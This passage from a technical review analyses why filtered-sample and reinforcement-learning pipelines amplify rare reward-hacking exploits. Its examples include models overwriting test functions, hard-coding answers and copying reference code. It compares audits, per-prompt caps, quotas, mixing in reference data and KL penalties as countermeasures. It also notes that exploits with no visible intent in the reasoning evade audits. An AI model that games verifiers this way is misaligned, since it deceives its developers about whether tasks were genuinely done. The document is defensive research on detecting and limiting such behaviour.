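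The correction can also fail on unsolved prompts. If only exploits pass on a prompt, G is zero and the acceptance rate equals H. For an update on that prompt alone, removing the part of the correction that changes the acceptance rate then removes the whole correction. A simpler version that skips this removal would still push against the exploit. In the experiment, the simpler version improved more slowly but did slightly better by the end of training, with 98.4 percent correct under full auditing.

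In the theory, the gradient of H shrinks as exploits become rarer, so the correction pushes against an exploit in proportion to how often the model currently produces it. Rescaling the correction to match the size of the ordinary training step removed this property in the language-model experiment. Both versions need fresh samples from the current model, so a developer who fine-tunes repeatedly on a fixed file could not simply add the correction.

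### Estimating the probability of an unseen exploit

An audit can find only exploits that have already appeared. EleutherAI tried to estimate the probability of exploits that are still too rare to appear in ordinary samples. It used importance sampling, which makes a rare event happen more often and then corrects the estimate for the increased frequency.

The researchers began the model's reasoning with a few words that tend to lead to an exploit, let the model finish, and recorded whether it cheated. They then weighted each exploit by p/q, where p is the probability that the model would have written those opening words itself and q is the probability that their source would. For example, if the model is 10,000 times less likely than the source to write each opening, and half of the openings lead to an exploit, the estimated probability of the exploit is 0.5/10,000, or one in 20,000.

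The openings have to resemble what the model would write itself, or p will be far too small. EleutherAI therefore fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning, prompted the copy to reason, and used the beginnings of that reasoning as openings. The copy had learned to cheat, but its style of reasoning stayed close to the original's.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on one set of exploits and tested it on others. They compared the estimates with the rate of exploits in ordinary samples.

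| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The early estimates were hundreds to about 100,000 times too low, and a later one was an impossible probability of more than 100 percent. A developer who trusted the first estimate would expect no exploits in 64,000 samples, but at the measured rate there would be about 19.

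The estimates were too low because the method was designed to find deliberate cheating. Of the 56 exploits found at checkpoint 15, 62.5 percent had no words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning, compared with 16.7 percent at checkpoint 44. Most of the early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to end in code the verifier wrongly accepted, and openings about cheating did not lead to these. An auditor who searches the reasoning for signs of intent would miss the same exploits when they are easiest to remove.

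The trend in the estimates was more informative than their size. The trend at early checkpoints alone perfectly separated the kinds of exploit that would later exceed 10 percent from those that would not. But there were only 16 cases, and most of the negative ones were easy to tell apart because they came from models trained on unrelated data. Only two of the negative cases came from the model trained on exploits. EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning throughout, so the method still needs to be tested on a reinforcement learning run where nobody knows beforehand which exploits will emerge.

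## Caps on repeated and near-duplicate successes

Caps on repetition limit how much of the retained set any one prompt or kind of answer can fill, so unlike audits, they don't depend on someone recognizing an exploit. Developers use three types of cap, which affect exploits differently.

| Device | What it compares | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt cap | Nothing, since it only counts a prompt's accepted samples | Samples over the limit, chosen at random or by a rule such as length |
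| De-duplication within a prompt | The text, equations, code structure or embeddings of answers to the same prompt | All but one of each group of similar answers |
| Template limit across prompts | The same features, across the whole retained set | Samples of one template beyond a fixed number |

Comparing code structure means ignoring variable names and layout. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

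### Why developers introduced caps

In ReST-EM, Singh and colleagues kept at most 10 accepted solutions per problem, because easy problems would otherwise have supplied far more of the training data than hard ones. They wanted diverse data and less overfitting on easy problems, and did not mention exploits. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) gives a similar reason for keeping at most two successes per task out of 30 attempts. The model trained on this capped data did slightly better than one trained on every success.

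Yuan and colleagues removed duplicates by comparing the list of equations in each correct answer. Order mattered, so 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 counted as different. When several answers shared a list, their algorithm favoured the one whose wording differed most from the other answers it had kept. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this reduced the number of correct answers per question from 53.3 to 5.25. They again wanted diverse answers, which they expected to help the model generalize. Three of the four models they compared did better with about 47,000 de-duplicated answers than with about 400,000 that included the duplicates.

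Caps are still used, though not everywhere. Yu kept at most eight successful runs per task. By contrast, *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a pipeline that made 10 attempts at each task and trained on all 6,548 runs that passed.

### Quotas for hard prompts

A cap limits how many correct answers each prompt can contribute, while a quota sets a target number, and sampling continues until the prompt reaches it. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adopted quotas in *DART-Math* after finding that a popular filtered dataset had no model-written solution for about half of the hardest MATH problems. They built two datasets of about 590,000 answers each. The first aimed for 40 correct answers per problem, and the second set each problem's target in proportion to how often the model failed it, up to 192. In the second dataset,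 the hardest MATH problems have an average of 107 answers each, and the grade-school problems of GSM8K have 8.5.

The quotas raised scores on MATH. After training on datasets of the same size, Llama3-8B scored 39.7 percent when every problem had equal attempts, 45.3 percent when every problem had equal successes, and 46.6 percent when hard problems had more successes. Models that were already strong in mathematics gained less.

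Tong and colleagues drew about 150 million samples for some 15,000 problems, roughly 10,000 each. An exploit with a probability of one in 1,000 would appear about ten times per problem. They also sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely outputs more frequent. Their verifier checked only whether the final answer matched a stored one. Few reusable tricks work against such a check, so most of the false positives were probably lucky or badly reasoned solutions. But Tong and colleagues suggest extending the method to programming, where a model may be able to tamper with the tests.

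Several newer pipelines also put extra effort into hard prompts. Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, worked with models that answer questions about images. They found that easy problems supplied a growing share of the retained set in each round, and tried several remedies:

- A cap of four successes per problem improved the final average score in three of four comparisons.
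- Padding, which repeats a problem's successes until every solved problem has equally many, improved it in all four, by 0.9 to 2.3 points.
- Guided resampling, which restarts the model partway through a successful answer to a problem with few successes, also improved it in all four.

Padding would copy a lone exploit as readily as a lone correct answer. Guided resampling could be worse, because the model would restart partway through the exploit and probably complete it again. Some evidence suggests that rare successes on hard problems are lower in quality. In a related experiment where the model corrected its own wrong answers, Guo and colleagues removed successes that contained no reasoning. The average score rose from 42.9 to 44.2, which they attribute to better data on hard problems.

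*FailForge* (2026) likewise pushes a model to solve programming tasks it keeps failing. Doubling the number of attempts recovered few of these tasks, so the pipeline writes guidance based on the failures and tries again with it. This can produce honest solutions that ordinary sampling would miss. But if a task's tests are broken, the guidance might lead to an exploit instead, as reflection did for GPT-4o mini.

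### Caps and quotas in the running example

The table applies different selection rules to the running example. The developer draws 64 samples per prompt under every rule except the quota. The de-duplication row assumes that the about 32 correct programs for a solvable prompt take five distinct forms, and the next row assumes that the exploit is always shorter than an honest program.

| Selection rule | Programs kept | Exploits | Share of exploits |
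|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every success | 28,864 | 64 | 0.22% |
| At most ten per prompt, chosen at random | 9,006 | 24 | 0.27% |
| At most four per prompt, chosen at random | 3,606 | 14 | 0.38% |
| One of each distinct form per prompt | 4,562 | 62 | 1.4% |
| At most two per prompt, shortest first | 1,806 | 64 | 3.5% |
| Exactly four per prompt, with unlimited attempts | 4,000 | 407 | 10.2% |

A cap of four reduces the programs kept per solvable prompt from about 32 to 4. Exploits on solvable prompts fall in proportion, from about 58 to 7. Unsolved prompts rarely have more than one or two successes, so the cap removes almost nothing there, and about 6 exploits remain. The share of all exploits that come from unsolved prompts rises from a tenth to nearly half.

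The cap raises the overall share because it erases counts, and the counts were the last trace of probability in the data. An uncapped file with 32 successes for one prompt and one for another still records that the model usually solves the first and rarely passes the second. Let K be the number of accepted samples out of N, c the cap and Z the acceptance rate. At the first gradient step, a prompt's expected contribution is

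E[min(K, c)] · ∇log Z = (E[min(K, c)] / Z) · ∇Z,

where E stands for the average over repeated sampling. Without a cap, the average of K is NZ, so the factor in front of ∇Z is N for every prompt, as under plain policy gradient. With 64 samples and a cap of four, the factor is about 8 for a solvable prompt and 64 for an unsolved one. With a quota of four, it is about 8 and 4,000. The cap therefore gives a prompt on which only the exploit passes 8 times as much weight as a solvable prompt, and the quota gives it 500 times as much.

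Limiting the number of attempts reduces the harm from quotas but doesn't eliminate it. Tong and colleagues found that 2,048 attempts were enough for over 90 percent of their problems to reach 40 successes. With a limit of 2,048 attempts and a quota of four, exploits in the running example would still make up 5.4 percent of the retained set.

De-duplication does more damage than a random cap because a rare exploit seldom has a duplicate on the same prompt. A random cap keeps a prompt's accepted answers in the same proportions, so correct programs remain 500 times as common as the exploit on solvable prompts. De-duplication removes repeated correct programs but keeps the exploit, leaving about five correct programs per exploit on any solvable prompt where the exploit appeared.

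The rule for choosing which samples survive a cap can also affect how many exploits remain. The SWE-Gym pipeline gives priority to successes that took the fewest rounds of model responses. This favours efficient solutions, but overwriting a test function may take fewer rounds than repairing a program. Yu chooses runs "at random, never by length", which avoids this bias.

A random cap lowers the number of exploits from 64 to about 14, which could help if their number matters more than their share, as in the backdoor experiments. But nearly all of the exploits it removes come from solvable prompts, where correct programs would have competed with them anyway. On balance, caps within a prompt worsen the problem caused by the missing probability weighting.

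### Limits across prompts

A limit across prompts is more likely to curb an exploit, because the exploit in the running example can reuse the same few lines on every prompt, while a correct program has to suit its prompt. Exploits that become locked in tend to be repetitive in this way, like the replaced test function in Countdown-Code.

Suppose the developer searches the whole retained set for shared blocks of code and keeps at most 10 programs with the same block. Under the quota of four, this cap reduces the number of exploits from 407 to 10, and their share from 10.2 to 0.3 percent. If the developer starts with every success instead of applying the quota, the cap reduces the share from 0.22 to 0.03 percent. The cap also applies in later rounds, so even if the exploit grew to 80 percent of the model's answers, only 10 examples could enter each new training set.

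Legitimate solutions also share code, such as the lines that read input, so a strict limit on similar programs would discard many of them. Large groups of similar programs are therefore better treated as candidates for an audit.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) suggests a way to find templates without comparing texts directly. The paper studies "template collapse", in which a model's reasoning no longer depends on the prompt. It measures how much more probable a piece of reasoning is under its own prompt than under others in the same batch. Under complete collapse, attempts to identify which of 64 prompts produced a piece of reasoning succeed 1.56 percent of the time, the rate expected by chance. The measure is meant for monitoring training, but a developer could also apply it to retained answers, because an exploit that ignores the task should be about equally probable under many prompts, however it is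 worded.

A template limit caps how many examples of an exploit enter the training set, but it doesn't restore probability weighting. Each exploit that remains still gets the same weight as any other sample. The limit also has no effect while an exploit is rare. For example, a limit of 100 would remove none of the 64 exploits in the uncapped set.

It is also unclear how low the cap would have to be. In the running example, a quota would leave 10 exploits, nearly all from prompts with no correct answers to compete with them. Just 19 successful exploits were enough to make an exploit GPT-4o mini's usual answer, although its training set contained nothing else.

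### How rewording defeats a limit

No published experiment appears to have tested caps against exploits in filtered-sample training. Wang and colleagues came close with their gradient clusters, but used them to select honest answers, not to limit repetition. *KnowRL* (2025) includes a near-duplicate check in its "reward hacking filter" for tasks that a model writes for itself. The check drops a new task if its wording overlaps too much with existing ones, but *KnowRL* again gives diversity as the reason.

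The nearest test used reinforcement learning on chess. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for positions with a single best solution that a chess engine finds only after a deep search. Within several hundred steps, nearly every position earned the reward, but the model was producing the same puzzle over and over.

Feng and colleagues then withheld the reward from positions whose arrangement of pieces resembled earlier ones, and rejected outputs that were too predictable. Training became stable, but the model learned to vary pieces that did not affect the puzzle while keeping the same tactic and solution. Adding a comparison of the winning moves, along with further filters, kept training stable over 5,000 steps. In longer runs, the reward and the variety of the outputs began to swing in opposite directions. A different exploit, placing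 more pieces on the board than a chess set contains, required a separate penalty.

The repeated puzzle met the stated criteria, so this was not quite an exploit of a faulty test. The model also received new rewards throughout training, whereas filtered-sample training uses a fixed file in each round. A similar change could still happen between rounds if a text filter removes exploits that look alike and keeps those that look different, because fine-tuning would then teach the model the more varied forms.

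Comparing code structure would catch a copy of an exploit with renamed variables, but not a program that disables the tests in a different way. Hard-coded answers are even harder to group because they differ from prompt to prompt. The chess results suggest comparing what answers do instead of how they look. For programs, a developer could record whether each one changes the test function when it runs. But a developer who can detect this has no reason to keep even 10 such programs.

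## Mixing in original data

Caps reduce the amount of model-written data in the training set. Mixing in original data adds material from other sources, so accepted samples make up a smaller share of the set. Developers usually do this to keep a model from drifting or forgetting, but exploit-free data should also dilute exploits. How much it dilutes them depends mainly on whether the added data include responses to the same prompts as the exploits.

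### What developers add, and how much

Four kinds of data are common:

- Human solutions to the same prompts. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, trained translation models on their own filtered translations together with human translations of the same sentences. ReST-EM is a later variant of this method.
- Demonstrations for other prompts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of Chinese language models, describes adding examples of aligned behaviour during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.
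- General pretraining text, which helps a model keep abilities that the new tasks do not exercise.
- Accepted samples from earlier rounds. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a pipeline that trains each new model on all the verified data so far, starting with a set such as human answers. In the loop that Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Spend Wisely*, analyse, each round uses only newly accepted samples.

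The share of original data varies widely. Gulcehre and colleagues sampled 25, 100 or 1,000 translations per sentence, depending on the dataset, so the one human translation made up about 4, 1 or 0.1 percent of the data before filtering. Yuan and colleagues kept about five distinct answers per question for one model, so the original solution would make up about a sixth of the total.

### A reference solution to the same prompt

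Suppose a developer has a reference solution, meaning a genuine solution from a trusted source, for a prompt on which the model's only success was an exploit. In every round, the reference makes up a share a of the training data on that prompt, and accepted samples make up the rest. With exact fitting, one round turns the old distribution into

new(y) = a · ref(y) + (1 − a) · old(y) · v(y) / Z,

where ref(y) is 1 for the reference and 0 for everything else.

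In the first round, only the exploit passes the verifier, so after training its probability is 1 − a and the reference's is a. In the next round, the model writes both and the verifier accepts both. Z is now 1, so the filter changes nothing, and mixing in the reference again multiplies the exploit's probability by another 1 − a. After t rounds, the exploit has probability (1 − a)^t. With a = 0.2, its probability is 80 percent after one round and about 11 percent after ten.

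In this result, a single accepted sample raises the exploit's probability to 80 percent whether it began at one in 1,000 or one in a million, and the probability then declines at the same pace in both cases. Mixing therefore weakens an exploit over time but does not restore probability weighting.

The calculation assumes that the verifier always accepts the reference, that the reference keeps the same share in every round, and that the developer draws enough samples for the accepted ones to reflect the model's probabilities. The outcome differs considerably under other conditions.

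| Training data on the prompt | Exploit after 1 round | Exploit after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| New accepted samples only | 100% | 100% |
| 20% reference in every round | 80% | 11% |
| 20% reference at first, then twice as many new samples each round | 80% | 63% |
| 20% reference at first, with equal batches of samples added and none discarded | 80% | 80% |
| 20% reference in every round, but the verifier rejects it | 80% | 80% |
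| Original data for other prompts only | 100% | 100% |

The third row matters because Yang and colleagues recommend increasing the number of accepted samples exponentially from round to round. They prove that with a constant number, the model falls short of the best possible reward with a probability of at least one quarter. Growth may improve the reward, but it means that a fixed stock of references makes up a shrinking share of the training data. In the fifth row, a defective test rejects the reference and every copy of it that the model writes, so the accepted samples are again all exploits.

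With one reference per prompt and no cap on accepted samples, the reference's share of the training data also shrinks as the exploit spreads. In the running example, an unsolved prompt that yields one exploit in 64 attempts begins with one exploit and one reference, so each gets half of the probability. In the next round, all 64 samples pass, and the reference is one training example in 65. After ten rounds, the exploit still makes up about 43 percent of answers. Although caps do little good by themselves, a cap of four accepted samples would keep the reference at a fifth or more of the data, and the exploit would fall to about 7 percent over the same ten rounds.

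### Original data for other prompts

Adding demonstrations for other prompts doesn't change the training data for the exploit's own prompt. If the model fits its training data exactly and nothing carries over between prompts, the exploit's rate on that prompt still reaches 100 percent, however many honest programs the developer adds for other prompts.

Real training has a limited number of steps, and mixing in original data leaves fewer of them for accepted samples. If a share a of the steps goes to original data, an exploit that starts at probability p and is the only success on its prompt takes about ln(1/p)/(1 − a) units of training to take over, instead of ln(1/p). With a = 0.2, an exploit that starts at one in 1,000 takes about 9 units instead of 7, and one that starts at one in a million takes about 17 instead of 14. The slowdown factor is the same however rare the exploit is at the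 start.

Original data can also help on prompts the model cannot solve, since a model trained on many honest programs may generalize and write honest ones there too. Contamination experiments give mixed evidence on how much this helps. Extra honest solutions may have limited the exploit in Countdown-Code, but a hundredfold increase in clean data barely weakened planted backdoors.

Data chosen to discourage exploits may work better than ordinary demonstrations. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that alignment examples, added after reward hacking appeared in early experiments, improved the model's alignment. The developers also removed build logs, leftover patches and other files that could reveal a solution, and told the model not to look for existing solutions. These other measures make it hard to tell how much the added data reduced exploits.

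### Why ReST used human data and ReST-EM did not

Gulcehre and colleagues kept the human translations "to ensure that the policies do not diverge". In their analysis, training on these translations keeps the model close to the human distribution, and they expected this to prevent collapse.

The human translations had to pass the same filter as the model's samples, a learned reward model with a threshold that rose in steps up to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward model sometimes gave a translation a higher score when the researchers repeated the sentence. A strict threshold could therefore drop a good human translation and keep a repetitive one, which would remove the protection that human data gives against this exploit.

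The results of ReST are mixed. BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations, did not change under ReST but fell by nearly 8 points under the online reinforcement learning that Gulcehre and colleagues used for comparison. They took the drop as a possible sign of reward hacking. But human raters' scores favoured one round of sampling over two, even though the reward model's scores kept rising in the second round. A small share of human data evidently did not stop the model from overfitting to the reward model. Neither result isolates the effect of the human translations, because they were in the training data throughout.

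Singh and colleagues left human solutions out of ReST-EM because such data "may not always be optimal for learning" and may be hard to get. They tested the first reason on the roughly 5,000 MATH questions for which they had a correct model-written solution. Fine-tuning on one model-written solution per question gave better results than fine-tuning on one human solution. They suggest that the model learns more easily from solutions that resemble its own writing. They relied on restarting from the base model to limit drift.

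ReST's argument for human data is about stability and ReST-EM's argument against it is about accuracy, so both can be right. Neither study measured whether human data reduced exploits. The comparison by Singh and colleagues also excludes the roughly 2,500 questions that the model had not solved. Those questions had human solutions too, which would be the only legitimate solutions in the training data if the model found an exploit. Although Singh and colleagues found that model-written solutions teach better, a developer could still add human solutions wherever the acceptance rate is low.

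### Accumulating or replacing earlier data

Much of the support for mixing comes from research on model collapse, in which successive models trained on their predecessors' outputs get steadily worse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models, with 9 million to about 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple stories, then had each model write a new collection of the same size. They trained the next model from scratch, either on the new stories alone or on the old and new stories together.

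The models' loss on held-out stories rose from round to round when new synthetic text replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the new text was added to that data. Models trained on equally large but fully synthetic collections still deteriorated, though more slowly, so the amount of text alone did not explain the difference.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a matching result for linear regression, where each model learns from its predecessor's predictions plus fresh random noise. After n rounds, the test error is

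- c · n with replacement, and
- c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) with accumulation,

where c depends on the noise, the number of input variables and the number of samples per round. The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, replacement gives an error of 10c and accumulation about 1.55c. The newest batch in round i makes up only 1/i of the accumulated data, which shrinks the effect of its noise on the squared error to 1/i².

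Later work largely supports this. *Collapse or Thrive* confirms that replacement leads to collapse in three settings, including fine-tuning language models. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) reports that a GPT-2 model collapsed when trained only on synthetic documents but improved when new real documents were added in each round. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) extends the theory to accumulated data in which new real samples arrive mixed with generated ones and nobody can tell them apart.

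Accumulation does not always prevent even model collapse, the problem it is meant to address. *A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) shows that adding more synthetic data per round moves the training mixture further from the real distribution, although the larger dataset also helps the model learn that mixture more accurately. *When Models Don't Collapse* proves that accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, but only under certain assumptions. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast even while all the original data remain in the training set.

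These studies measure loss of quality or diversity, such as worse predictions of real text, and not exploits. The difference matters because the regression proof relies on noise that is independent between rounds, so that errors partly cancel. A flawed verifier accepts the same exploit every time, so these errors don't cancel. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list amplification of artifacts as separate from the phenomenon they studied, and leave human filtering of the data to future work.

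Accumulation can be a drawback when an exploit is already in the data. As the table shows, when a reference is added once and then accumulated with the model's samples, the exploit stays at 80 percent indefinitely. An exploit accepted in an early round also stays in the file after the developer repairs the verifier, unless the developer runs the repaired verifier on the old samples.

Accumulation does help against an exploit that appears late, because it slows the exploit's growth in the training data and leaves time for an audit. If exploits make up 0.2 percent of nine equal batches and 80 percent of the tenth, they make up about 8 percent of the accumulated data, compared with 80 percent if each batch replaced the last.

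Two theoretical studies include a selection step, which brings them closer to filtered-sample training. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same kind of recursion as above, but adds a user who picks one of K samples and is more likely to pick those with a higher reward. It proves that if the starting model matches the reference data and outputs differ in reward, the average reward stays above its starting value in every later round, however large the share of reference data. If the reward has a flaw, gains from exploiting it count towards that increase.

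Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model can drift from the reference data, but it applies only if those data make up more than (K − 1)/K of the training set, where K is the number of samples to choose from. For four samples, that is more than 75 percent, far above the shares that ReST used.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, tested whether real data counteracts faulty selection. They repeatedly retrained an image generator on images chosen partly by simulated malicious users, with varying amounts of real images mixed in. The real images pulled the generator back towards the mix of subjects in the real data, but not towards what honest users preferred. Dilution would be expected to have this effect, because the faulty selection continues in every round.

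### Prompts without a reference

The recursion for same-prompt data is most useful on prompts that the model cannot solve but someone else has solved. Many tasks have no existing solution, even when a program can check the result.

In the running example, suppose the developer samples each prompt until it has four successes and has one reference for each of the 900 solvable prompts. Adding the references lowers the share of exploits in the training set from 10.2 to 8.3 percent. But the 100 unsolved prompts still have no training examples other than their 400 exploits.

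*Kevin* (2025) gives an example of this from a project that used reinforcement learning to train models to write fast programs for graphics processors. The tasks included a working but unoptimized reference implementation in PyTorch, a programming library. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied or called that implementation instead of writing its own. The paper explains that when a model cannot produce a correct program, such exploits are probably the only samples that earn a reward. Adding the reference implementations to the training data would have made the problem worse, because copying them was the exploit. The researchers instead switched to a 32-billion-parameter model that could solve more of the tasks. When that model also found ways to leave the hard parts in PyTorch, they gave no reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators.

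## Anchoring to the base model

On many hard prompts a developer has no trusted solution to add, but always has the base model, which in the running example writes the exploit only once in 1,000 attempts. Anchoring limits how far training can move the model away from that starting point. Developers do this in three ways:

- A KL penalty subtracts from the training objective an amount that grows with the divergence between the trained model and the base model.
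- A restart throws away the weights at the end of each round and fine-tunes the base model afresh on the newest retained set.
- A step limit restricts how much training can change the model at a time, by clipping large updates, training for few epochs or adjusting only a small set of added weights.

Of the five usual safeguards, only the KL penalty restores probability weighting, but it does so partially and slows learning. Restarts do not restore the weighting, and step limits mostly delay the exploit.

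### The optimum under a KL penalty

Let π(y) be the trained model's probability of output y. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximizes

Σ π(y) · v(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/base(y)).

The first sum is the acceptance rate. The second is the KL divergence from the base model, and β sets how much it counts. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one output to another cannot raise the total. The derivative with respect to π(y), which is v(y) − β · ln(π(y)/base(y)) − β, must therefore be the same for every output. Solving for π(y) gives

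π(y) = base(y) · exp(v(y)/β) / C,

where C makes the probabilities add up to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and exp(v(y)/β) as the evidence.

With a pass-or-fail verifier, the evidence is exp(1/β) for an accepted output and 1 for a rejected one. Training can therefore multiply the odds of an accepted output by at most exp(1/β), and the output's original probability is back in the result as a factor. If accepted outputs start with total probability p, they end with

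p · exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p · exp(1/β)).

| Accepted outputs before training | Plain filtering | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% (a solvable prompt) | 100% | almost 100% | 99.3% | 88% |
| 1% | 100% | 99.6% | 60% | 6.9% |
| 0.1% (an unsolved prompt) | 100% | 96% | 13% | 0.7% |
| 0.0001% | 100% | 2.2% | 0.015% | 0.0007% |

On an unsolved prompt, moving all the probability onto the exploit would raise the expected reward by almost 1 and incur a penalty of β · ln(1,000), or about 6.9β. At β = 0.2 the penalty is 1.4, more than the gain, so the optimum puts only 13 percent of the probability on the exploit. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.7, and the optimum puts 96 percent on it.

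The weighting gives only partial protection because an exploit still dominates once p · exp(1/β) is much larger than one. An exploit that starts with a probability of one in 1,000 ends below one half only if β is above about 0.145, and one that starts at one in a million only if β is above about 0.072. At β = 0.05, even the one-in-a-million exploit ends at 99.8 percent. A developer who does not know how rare the exploits are therefore cannot know whether a given β is large enough.

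A well-chosen β greatly reduces the exploit with little loss of correct programs. In the running example, plain filtering with unlimited samples and exact fitting produces the exploit in 10.2 percent of answers across all 1,000 prompts and correct programs in 89.8 percent. With β = 0.2, the exploit falls to 1.5 percent and correct programs fall only to 89.2 percent. With β = 0.5, the exploit falls to 0.2 percent, but correct programs fall to 79 percent.

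### Genuine solutions get the same treatment

The formula accounts for quality only through the verifier's score, so a genuine solution that starts at one in 1,000 also ends at 13 percent when β is 0.2. The penalty therefore slows learning on problems the model rarely solves, which are the ones developers most want it to learn.

The penalty also does not favor a genuine solution over an exploit on the same prompt. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in image generators, gives the ratio between the probabilities of any two outputs at the optimum as their ratio under the base model multiplied by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is their difference in reward. Two accepted outputs have the same reward, so their ratio stays at its base-model value for every β. For example, suppose that on some prompt one of the base model's attempts in 100 is correct and one in 1,000 is the exploit. At the optimum, these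 shares rise to 57 and 6 percent with β = 0.2, and to 91 and 9 percent with β = 0.1, but the correct solution remains ten times as likely as the exploit.

Kruszewski and colleagues prove that as β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the filtered distribution, so plain filtering is the limiting case of a weak penalty. They also point out that some developers set β to exactly zero. The objective is then just the acceptance rate, which any mixture of accepted outputs maximizes, so it no longer fixes the ratio of correct programs to exploits. A small positive β does not guarantee variety either. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that with weak penalties and equal rewards, the target distribution itself tends to be concentrated.

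Two analyses of training dynamics agree with this. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proves that repeated GRPO updates with a penalty converge to a success rate that depends on β and the base model's success rate, and is always higher than the base model's. On an unsolved prompt, the only successes are exploits, so the penalty limits the rise in the exploit rate but never reverses it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models reinforcement learning with a verifier that makes errors. Without a penalty, bad answers in this model either disappear or take over completely. Any positive β instead leads to a stable mixture of good and bad answers, but the share of bad answers can approach 100% as β shrinks.

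Experiments with learned reward models are less encouraging. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites the finding that, at the same KL distance from the base model, adding an explicit KL penalty increased the reward being optimized but not the true reward. In practice, the penalty offered little benefit over stopping training early.

### Similar penalties that lose the weighting

The penalty analysed so far is used in reinforcement learning. The obvious way to adapt it to filtered-sample training is to add a penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning loss, as *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) describes. The resulting formula looks much the same but has a very different effect on rare exploits.

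The direction of the divergence matters too. The penalty above averages over what the trained model writes. Some methods average over what the base model writes, which is called forward KL. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for expected reward under forward KL:

π(y) = β · base(y) / (λ − v(y)),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. When only a rare exploit passes, λ is just above 1, so the rejected outputs together keep a probability of about β and the exploit gets the remaining 1 − β, however rare it was.

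The next table shows the result of each combination on a prompt where only the exploit passes, with β = 0.2. The results hold if training reaches the exact optimum and, for imitation, if every training example carries its own penalty.

| What training maximizes | Penalty averages over | Exploit from one in 1,000 | Exploit from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | Trained model's outputs | 13% | 0.015% |
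| Expected reward | Base model's outputs | 80% | 80% |
| Imitation of retained samples | Trained model's outputs | 66% | 38% |
| Imitation of retained samples | Base model's outputs | 83% | 83% |

Only the combination in the top row keeps a rare exploit rare. Imitation weakens the anchor because its objective is ln π(y), which can rise by almost 14 for a sample that starts at one in a million, whereas the reward can never rise by more than 1. Forward KL removes the weighting altogether because it only requires the base model's usual answers to keep some probability, and the exploit isn't among them. The combination in the bottom row is equivalent to making one sixth of the training data outputs from the base model.

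Developers may have a reason to choose the wrong direction of KL penalty, because it can give higher accuracy. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) combined forward KL with a loss that weights tokens by their probability. They tried both directions, and forward KL did better on medical questions. After training on 10,000 such questions with this method, a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters averaged 42.0 percent on three medical benchmarks, compared with 33.4 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning with a KL penalty but no token weights gave 31.0 percent, slightly below the model's score of 31.4 percent before fine-tuning. On mathematics, with a Qwen model, the penalty made almost no difference. Keeping a frozen copy of the base model raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes, though a version with small adapters needed only 41.

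*Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes a later use of the method to fine-tune a model with 744 billion parameters, with a penalty coefficient of 0.1. The penalty applies only to the tokens in the training examples. By the formula in the report, its push against a token that has become more likely cannot exceed 0.1, compared with a strength of 1 for ordinary fine-tuning's push in the token's favor. The anchor alone would therefore not hold back a rare exploit, and any protection would have to come from the token weights.

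Fine-tuning can reach the optimum in the top row if the developer keeps the rejected samples. Singh and colleagues mention a related method, reward-weighted regression, which weights each sample by the exponential of its reward instead of discarding failures. With β = 0.2, an accepted sample would count 148 times as much as a rejected one. Given unlimited samples from the base model, fitting the weighted samples exactly yields base(y) · exp(v(y)/β) / C. The method works less well with 64 samples, because one exploit among 63 failures gets 148/(148 + 63), or 70 percent, of the probability, whether the base model's probability of producing it was one in 1,000 or one in a million.

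### The heavy-tail objection

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) makes the best-known argument against relying on KL penalties. It treats the reward as the sum of an output's true value and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, a model can earn an enormous average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model and being no more useful.

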